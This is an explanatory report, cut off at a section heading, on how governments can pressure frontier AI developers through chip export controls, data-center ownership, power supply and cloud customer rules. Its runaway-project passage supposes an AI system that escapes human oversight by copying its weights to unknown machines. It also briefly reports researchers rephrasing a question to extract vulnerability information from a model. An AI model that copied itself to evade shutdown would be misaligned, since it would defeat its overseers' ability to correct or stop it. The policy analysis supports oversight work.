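# Government leverage over frontier AI developers through physical infrastructure

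## What does a frontier AI developer depend on that a government can reach?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training these models takes specialized chips, buildings to hold them, network connections and as much electricity as a city uses. Governments have legal powers over all of these. They license chip exports, grant permits for construction and air pollution, and regulate the grid. Some can also direct companies or take over property in an emergency. Physical leverage is the ability to change what a developer does by granting, limiting or cutting off access to chips, sites, power or networks. How much leverage a government has depends on who supplies the developer and whether officials could act in time against a project that had become dangerous.

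### Training a model and running it

An AI model consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The model predicts the next piece of a text, or attempts a task, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Chips repeat this an enormous number of times. Many thousands of them share the work and must keep exchanging results, so developers prefer to put them close together on one fast network.

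Once training ends, anyone who holds the weights can run the model by loading them into the memory of some chips and computing an answer to each request. One running copy needs far fewer chips than training did, though a company with millions of users runs many copies at once. The weights are stored as a file, so cutting the power to a data center stops the computing there without erasing them. The model can still run wherever someone has a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips.

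Compute is the usual word for the processing power of these chips. Developers rent much of it from cloud providers, which run large numbers of computers and sell access to them over a network. When Anthropic prepared to list its shares in October 2026, it told investors that its work depended on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its main cloud suppliers, and it also rents from SpaceX.

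Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest AI data centers, found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Sites this large are hard to hide. Chips give off heat, so most sites have rows of cooling machines that satellites can photograph, and builders must file permits with local authorities. Epoch AI uses this evidence to estimate a site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone. The estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is good enough to find a frontier site and judge its size, but the evidence is much less help in learning who is using the chips, which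 Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists among the things that imagery can leave unclear.

### One site: Abilene, Texas

OpenAI's largest working site is outside Abilene, in west Texas. It is the first of several sites that OpenAI and its partners are developing under the name Stargate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its IT power at 824 megawatts (MW) and its capital cost at $31.2 billion. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Cooling and other equipment bring the campus's planned total to about 1,200 MW.

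The site has eight buildings. Crusoe (2025), the company that built them, designed each to run up to 50,000 Nvidia chips on a single network, or about 400,000 chips across the site. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, an older chip. Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, assuming that all eight buildings have been working since the start of November 2026. On September 10, Oracle, the cloud company that supplies OpenAI there, had confirmed only six of them, with 618 MW. On November 23, Oracle called the campus "nearly complete" and said OpenAI's Astra-6 model was trained there.

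Epoch AI ranks Abilene as the world's third-largest site by power, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee (1,246 MW) and the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic (1,037 MW). No single site holds a large part of the world's compute. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), so Abilene holds about a twentieth of that. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced developers together had access to less than half of the world's AI compute then. The rest runs other companies' services, from ordinary cloud computing to the systems that recommend posts and videos. If a developer lost its main site, there would be plenty of suitable chips elsewhere, but it could use them only if their owners had some to spare and were willing to rent them out.

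### Who owns the site and who runs it

OpenAI uses the Abilene data center but owns little of it. Oracle owns the chips. Crusoe built the buildings in a joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, on a campus owned by Lancium, an energy and land company. One large cloud company has a long lease on the whole campus, and JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that worked on the deal. Electricity comes from the Texas grid over the utility AEP Texas's lines, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*, and from a 300 MW gas-fired plant on the site.

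A government that wanted to stop the computing at Abilene could therefore send its order to any of several companies. Each company could physically do different things, and what kept running afterwards would depend on which company received the order.

| Order addressed to | What the company could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End its training runs and withdraw its models | Working chips, and the weights in OpenAI's hands |
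| Oracle | Switch off the chips or close OpenAI's access to them | OpenAI's computing with other suppliers |
| Crusoe | Cut power and cooling inside the buildings | OpenAI's computing at other sites |
| AEP Texas | Disconnect the campus from the grid | The gas plant, with about a quarter of the power the full campus needs |

Whether the law lets a government give each of these orders is a separate question, and the answer varies by site. OpenAI has seven Stargate sites in the United States, with several different builders. SoftBank is to own the hardware at two of them and Oracle at the other five. The planned campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is to generate all its power from gas on site, so an order to a utility would have no effect there. The same order would have a large effect on the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, which will buy all its power from the local utility.

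Anthropic's arrangements are even more divided. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reported that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had yet to begin. In one set of deals, a company created for the purpose buys racks of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Other companies own the buildings that will house such racks. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites, the developer TeraWulf sponsors the owners, and another company, Fluidstack, rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic. If the payments stop, Broadcom covers part of the lenders' losses on the chips and Google covers part of their losses on the buildings, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026).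 An order that put Anthropic out of business would therefore also cost Broadcom and Google money, which gives two much larger companies a reason to oppose it.

Suppliers also have leverage through their contracts. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's May 2026 share prospectus on an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, and which either side can end on 90 days' notice. A government that could persuade SpaceX to give notice would need no new law, though 90 days is far too slow for an emergency.

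### What a government might want

Officials might use physical leverage to slow a developer's growth, stop a particular system immediately, or bargain over the developer's behavior. A tool that works for one of these aims can be useless for another.

Export controls, which require a government license before listed goods go abroad, mainly limit a developer's flow of new chips rather than its stock of chips already running. Refusing a building permit does the same. How much these measures slow a developer depends on how fast its stock would otherwise have grown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock at Abilene was 509,000 H100-equivalents in late July 2026 and had doubled by the start of November. If no more chips had come into service after July, OpenAI would have missed the doubling but kept the chips it had. Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so a government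 that blocked only new contracts might wait a year or more to see any effect.

To stop an AI system immediately, someone has to switch off the already installed chips that are running it, or cut their power or network connection, everywhere a copy is running. Leaving one copy in operation may defeat the purpose. Officials who want only to slow a developer down can miss a few sites and still do so.

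Bargaining depends on what the developer expects the government to do. A government might offer a faster grid connection to a company that lets outside inspectors test its models, or threaten to hold up chips for one that refuses. This can work without the government shutting down any computers. But the developer has to believe the threat, and it has reason to doubt one that would also hurt the government or the many businesses that use the same data centers. The developer must also expect the pressure to end once it complies, or it gains nothing by complying.

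### Runaway projects

The hardest case for any of these powers is a runaway project, in which an AI project's capabilities grow faster than outsiders can respond because its developer will not stop or no longer controls the system. A developer that refuses to stop calls for a different response than one that has lost control, and both cases are harder than one in which the developer does as the government asks.

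A cooperating developer can stop its own system faster than anyone else, since it knows where the copies are running and has the authority to shut them down. It can comply with a government order even if it disagrees. In June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported that the company then sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the restriction.

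A developer that resists can go to court, delay, or move its work. Moving has become easier. Anthropic has spent years building software that distributes its computing among four families of chips and several clouds, to hold down costs and avoid depending on any one supplier. Nothing suggests that the company means to use it to evade an order, but any developer with such a system could lose a supplier and keep working with less computing power. The government would then have to turn to enough chip owners, building owners, and power companies at once that the developer could not move its work elsewhere.

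Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. The developer may want to help but be unable to end the problem alone, for instance because the system has copied its weights to machines the developer does not know about. Oracle or a utility could still switch off the known sites, which might help a great deal if the system needed many chips, but that would not stop a copy running on someone else's computers. The developer's records would be the best guide to where the copies had gone, so a government would want help from the developer's engineers, whatever it thought of their past conduct.

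### Detect, decide, order, carry out

Using any power over a developer takes the same four steps. Somebody must detect that a project is dangerous, an official with authority must decide to act, the government must give an order that binds a particular company, and people must carry it out. If any step fails, the system keeps running. The Anthropic case of June 2026 involved all four steps in a mild form.

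According to press accounts that Roytburg cites, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, found that they could get Fable 5 to give out information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Amazon's motives came under suspicion because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells rival models. Satellite images would not have revealed the problem, because they show only that a site exists and roughly how much power it can use, and one data center can run many jobs for many customers. The public record of sites is also incomplete. In September 2026, Epoch AI's data covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

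Anthropic contested the decision, calling the vulnerabilities minor and saying that competing models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal in any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained that none of the government's reasoning was public. The evidence about a runaway project might be just as disputed, and officials would have less time to weigh it.

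The order was an export control that, on its face, barred only foreign nationals, but it had the effect of a shutdown order, a binding government instruction to stop training, running or offering an AI system. Anthropic carried it out itself, without anyone having to enter a data center or disconnect a power line, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if the developer refused. To force a shutdown at Abilene, the government would have to find staff at Oracle, Crusoe or AEP Texas who were willing to act against a customer, and stop power from the gas plant as well as the grid. For computers in another country, it would have to ask that country's government to shut them down.

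## What can controls on chip exports stop?

American companies design most of the chips that frontier developers use, so the US government can decide which foreign developers may buy the best ones. Its export controls limit new deliveries rather than chips already running, and they hardly apply to a developer whose data centers are in the United States.

### How a license requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a control list of goods, software and technology with possible military uses. Advanced AI chips are listed under code 3A090, and the servers that contain them under 4A090. An exporter finds the entry for its product and checks whether the destination, buyer or intended use calls for a license. If so, the exporter applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. For the most sensitive exports,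 BIS starts from a presumption of denial. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that exporters may not supply without a license, even if exports to their country would not otherwise need one.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and many reach their buyers without passing through the United States. US law covers these chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad falls under US controls if its maker used certain US technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment depends on them. Every advanced chip factory uses American tools. A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip and orders it from TSMC therefore needs US permission, even though neither company is American.

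A factory may not know who really ordered a chip or what it is for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore required factories and chip packagers to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise in one of a few permitted ways.

BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a license for a particular product or customer. This "is informed" letter takes effect without a published rule. Nvidia disclosed one in August 2022, about six weeks before the first general chip rule. Another letter, in April 2025, stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China, although the company had slowed the chip down to stay within the limits. By July the government had promised to license the H20.

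General rules can take effect almost as fast. BIS filed its latest chip rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026. The rule took effect three days later, and the public has 60 days from then to comment. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so officials close to the president can evidently issue a rule through BIS when they want to.

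### Controls on the tools that make chips

A country that cannot buy chips may try to make them, but the machines it needs come from only a few places. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Since September 2023 the Netherlands has also required export licenses for the better models of an older type, deep ultraviolet immersion machines. Japan, another large supplier, began requiring export licenses for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment in July 2023. Taiwan controls exports of chips as well as tools. In June 2025 it added Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading manufacturer of them, to a list of buyers that Taiwanese companies can supply only with a government permit.

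The United States wants these countries to go further and has ways to press them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction over chip-making equipment made abroad but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban the export of all ASML's immersion machines to China, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), an interview with Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. McGuire expects Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year.

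Controls on chipmaking tools are the slowest form of leverage over chips. If ASML does not deliver a machine this year, the factory that would have used it can make fewer chips in later years. That may matter a great deal to China's position in the 2030s, but it would not affect a model already in training.

### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The first general rule, issued on October 7, 2022, restricted exports to China of advanced chips, goods for supercomputers and equipment for chip factories, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that calculated almost as fast as the restricted ones but had slower connections to one another. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the thresholds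 to cover those chips too. It also extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they took delivery.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. It also put the weights of some AI models on the control list. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May, the Trump administration, under pressure from industry and allied governments, announced it would not enforce the rule.

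Controls on China then loosened. On December 8, 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more capable chip than the H20, to Chinese buyers if the US government received a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, chips must have a total processing performance (a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are over the limit. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's drive to replace American chips. China also limits what its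 companies may buy.

The rule of November 2026 tightened controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, lists the main changes:

- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale.
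- Exporters need a license for chips that they know will go into a data center renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.
- Factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled one.
- Most of the diffusion rule is formally gone, including the control-list entry for model weights.

BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and can still change it. Congress may also limit what the administration can undo. McGuire expects the AI Overwatch Act to pass this year and says it would write the restrictions on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months.

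In just over four years, the US government has tightened its rules on chip exports, adopted a worldwide system, abandoned it, allowed sales it used to refuse, and tightened the rules again. A foreign developer facing a cut-off therefore has some reason to stockpile chips and wait for the policy to change.

### Why a US developer has little to fear

A chip shipped from Taiwan to Texas does not need a US export license, because it is entering the United States. OpenAI could therefore fill another site like Abilene without BIS's approval. McGuire points out that US controls do not even prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Aivres, the US affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, can therefore buy chips without a license.

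Export controls affect an American company when it builds abroad. BIS wrote the exemption for US companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil into the November rule, and could remove it or refuse it to a particular developer. That would close off some places to expand, but the developer could send the same chips to a site in the United States.

The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models was a restriction on foreign nationals and did not affect the company's supply of chips. To deny chips to a US developer, the government would have to use a power other than export control or persuade the suppliers. Taiwan could in principle block exports of TSMC's chips to an American buyer, but it relies on the United States for its defense and would be very unlikely to do so against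 Washington's wishes.

### What an embargo would do to a developer's compute

Suppose that a government did manage to cut off a developer's new chips completely. If the developer's stock would otherwise have doubled every *d* months, then after *t* months it would have grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Under the embargo it stays where it was. The developer is therefore left with a share of

2^(−*t*/*d*)

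of the compute that it would have had. Epoch AI's figure of seven months for the doubling of the largest single site is a reasonable first value for *d*, although it tracks the record site and not any one developer's total. With *d* = 7 the developer has 74% of its expected compute after three months and 30% after a year. If its stock would have doubled only once a year, it would still have 50% after twelve months.

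Chips fail, and an embargo would cut off replacements, so if a fraction *f* fails each year, the estimate must be multiplied by (1 − *f*)^(*t*/12). Some chips may also get through the embargo. If a share *s* of the chips the developer would have bought still arrives, the developer keeps *s* + (1 − *s*) × 2^(−*t*/*d*) of its expected compute, before accounting for failures. The table uses *d* = 7 and, as illustrations, *f* = 5% and *s* = 20%.

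| Months of embargo | Share of expected compute, no failures or leaks | With 5% of chips failing each year | With a fifth of new chips still arriving | Original chips still working at 5% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 73% | 79% | 99% |
| 6 | 55% | 54% | 64% | 97% |
| 12 | 30% | 29% | 44% | 95% |
| 24 | 9% | 8% | 27% | 90% |

The last column matters most for a runaway project. A year into a perfect embargo, the developer is far behind where it hoped to be, but it still has 95% of the chips it started with. If those chips were enough to train and run a dangerous system on the first day, they are almost certainly enough a year later, and better software may let the developer do more with them. An embargo can help if the danger lies in a larger model that the developer has yet to train. Even then, it starts to slow the developer only after the last delivery has been installed, and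 a company that expects an embargo can buy extra chips beforehand.

Leaks also matter more over time. If a fifth of the blocked chips still reach the developer, its compute after three months is 79% of what it expected, rather than 74%. After two years, the same leak triples its compute, from 9% of what it expected to 27%.

### How chips get past the controls

Nobody knows how many chips China has obtained illegally. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. If each was about as powerful as an H100, that would be roughly 2% of the AI compute that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and less than half of what OpenAI now has at Abilene. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate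 from the little over ten smuggling schemes that investigators and journalists have found. Feldgoise notes that it changes greatly depending on whether half or 90% of the trade remains hidden.

Smugglers have many opportunities to divert chips, because a chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and most of this happens outside the United States. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal, first reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. BIS has few people to track these transactions, and Transformer's *Chip location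 verification is the new export control battleground* calls its resources "extremely constrained."

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows that a buyer with the right paperwork can obtain large numbers of AI chips despite export controls. According to McGuire, who draws partly on reporting by *The New York Times*, the United States blocked sales in October 2023 to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they operated. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new company in Singapore, and four days after that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers then, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and raised billions of dollars, which it spent on AI chips. Its suppliers needed no license because on paper it was a Singaporean company. Nvidia reportedly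 put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China. He did not say how many chips were smuggled. McGuire thinks this was the most important question at the hearing, because the number would show how much damage the smuggling has done.

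In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) also wrote that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. Whether that is a sufficient defense depends on what the company had reason to suspect. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and investigators can infer that awareness from a seller's willful avoidance of the facts. Senators cited this definition in a letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that asked the Commerce Department to pause and review all active export licenses for advanced Nvidia chips.

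Export controls still hinder developers who smuggle chips, because smuggling costs money, takes time and may leave them with a mix of chips and no support from the manufacturer. But a government cannot rely on an embargo to keep chips out, and a developer can avoid the risks of smuggling by renting chips that are legally in another country. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports at the hearing that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

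### Checking where a chip is

BIS usually doesn't know where a chip is after the first sale. Several groups want exporters to be able to check its location later, and the method with the most support measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. As *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes it, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than light travels in half that time. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server.

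A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from a server by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds even if the signals traveled at the speed of light. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the location estimate is rough, though often good enough to tell one country from another. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device near the server, or leave the chip offline. If the chip doesn't reply, investigators have a reason to look for it but don't know where it went.

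CSET's researchers compared timed messages with GPS, other network-based methods, inventory software and three forms of inspection. Only timed messages and physical inspections met their standards for accuracy and security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

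The Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind on advanced chips that leave the United States or move between or within other countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and negotiators are considering it for the annual defense bill. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including periodic audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that a company could move smuggled chips elsewhere before a scheduled audit. Commerce could address this by making inspections unannounced. The requirement does not cover chips that stay in the United States, so it would not help officials monitor a domestic developer.

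The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," but Nvidia seems to disagree in private. Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer and a sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says prototypes already work on H100 chips. It also complains that the industry wants proof at global scale before any deployment, which would make such proof impossible to get.

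A more serious objection is that a chip's location reveals little about how it is used. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or train a model for a Chinese intermediary, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. Location checks would catch a chip that had moved to Shenzhen, but they would have done much less about a company like Megaspeed if it had kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them out.

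Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software helps to detect smuggling, according to the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. While developing it, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that customers would install the software themselves (*Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*). It may be useful to honest owners, but smugglers can choose not to install it.

### Chips that need permission to run

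Some proposals would let a government limit the use of chips after they are sold. According to Reuters, Foster planned a bill in 2025 to stop chips from starting up without a proper export license. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stronger form, in which a small processor on the chip needs a signed certificate and the chip stops working if an outside party stops renewing it. The paper also discusses limiting how many chips can work together, which would hinder large training runs but allow ordinary use, and requiring several parties to sign before a frontier training run can begin.

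*5G CATS* (2026) proposes a chip that combines permission with location, using signals from mobile phone networks. The paper notes that existing location checks only produce a report, which the regulator or exporter must then act on. The proposed chip would include the means to act against a device outside its authorized area.

Unlike an embargo, an expiring certificate could affect chips that a developer already had. It would also work against a developer that refused to cooperate, since officials would only have to withhold the next renewal. How quickly it worked would depend on how long each certificate lasted. A month-long certificate could leave a dangerous system running for weeks, but if certificates lasted only an hour, any fault in the renewal service would cause an outage for every customer. Officials would also have to know which chips the developer was using. At a cloud provider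 those can change from day to day, and a mistake could shut down a hospital's software along with the AI model.

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. The danger is real, because anyone who stole the signing keys could keep banned chips running or threaten to disable a large part of the world's AI compute. Splitting the keys among several organizations would make theft harder, but it would also let any one of them block a renewal. Foreign buyers might still buy Chinese chips instead of ones the US government could turn off.

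Location checks and remote limits on chips could not be ready quickly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that a firmware update, a change to the basic software inside a chip, could add location checks to chips already in use. But an owner might be able to reinstall the old version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that the H100's protection against this is probably too weak, so reliable checks might need new chips. It estimates that tracking by timed messages would take two to four years to be ready. Remote limits need even stronger protection because owners have a strong incentive to defeat them.

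Older chips would remain in use after the new ones arrived. If a developer's stock doubled every seven months and every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would make up 30% of the stock after a year and 9% after two. But their number would barely have changed, and the developer could still use them to train any model it could have trained before.

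## What can governments see and stop through cloud providers?

A cloud provider can cut a customer off from chips that are already running, which export controls cannot do. It also keeps records of who rents its chips and for how long. A know-your-customer rule gives a government some of that information by requiring providers to verify who their customers are and report some of them. Banks have followed such rules for decades, mainly to catch money laundering.

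Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying know-your-customer rules to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that providers could warn officials of a sudden advance in AI capabilities, and that renting out compute would give a government finer control than selling chips, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time. The scheme would apply to customers whose compute use exceeds a threshold, which officials would adjust as the technology changed.

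### What a provider would have to do

The most detailed US version is a rule that BIS proposed in January 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, includes its text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Before opening an account, a provider would have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If all of them were US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply.

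Foreign customers would have to give their names, addresses, contact details, means of payment and where they would use the service. The provider would also record the IP addresses they connected from and check their identity through documents or other evidence. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Each provider would write its own procedures for customers it could not identify, including when to refuse them, monitor them more closely or close their accounts.

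According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's alert *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that they knew could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. As in export law, knowledge included awareness of a high probability. The proposed definition listed evading human control through deception as a dangerous capability, so the reports might have covered some of the systems most likely to cause a loss of control. BIS planned to set the technical thresholds later.

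According to the National Law Review, the proposal would also have let the Commerce Department itself prohibit or restrict access to US cloud services. This power was aimed at foreign persons and jurisdictions, so the department could not have used it to cut off an American developer.

Industry objected to having to judge what customers were training. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a trade group for internet companies asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would be fair to providers that cannot see what a customer is doing, but a customer with something to hide could sign a false certification.

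### Six years without a final rule

The US effort to verify foreign cloud customers began as a measure against hackers. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023 added a requirement to report the training of large models and extended the checks to foreign companies that resell US cloud services (Arnold & Porter, 2024). Three months later, BIS published the proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

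The public had until April 29, 2024 to comment. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024), an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists no later step. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. Almost six years after the 2021 order, US cloud providers still have no general legal duty to identify their foreign customers.

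In the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, the agency warned that a cloud provider could be aiding a violation if a customer trained a controlled model on the provider's computers and then exported the weights without a license. Providers were therefore expected to ask customers whether they planned to export the model (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025).

A newer bill is weaker than the 2024 proposal. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill could help any providers that want to report customers but hesitate for legal reasons. It would do little about a provider that preferred to keep a large customer.

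### Renting chips that a company may not buy

For years, export law did not restrict renting chips remotely. BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that no one could legally ship to it in China.

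The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by letting the Commerce Department require licenses for remote use. Its definition of remote access covers a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection (Congress Docket, *Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). As of mid-November, only the House had passed it (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press).

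The November 2026 chip rule closes part of the gap without new legislation by requiring a license for data centers that rent significant amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, and the rule treats companies from other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. A data center that starts serving such a customer after receiving its chips also needs a license. Data centers that were already serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future chips.

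"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of the computing power at Abilene. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to a group of data centers if they are networked to work as one. A Chinese developer could still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected companies, but it would struggle to use the chips together for a large training run.

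The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. This complicates enforcement, because the same chips can train a language model. A provider would have to know what its customer was computing to be sure the exemption applied.

BIS describes the new restriction as covering overseas data centers, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it. The 2024 proposal would have required US providers to identify this kind of customer.

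### What a provider can observe

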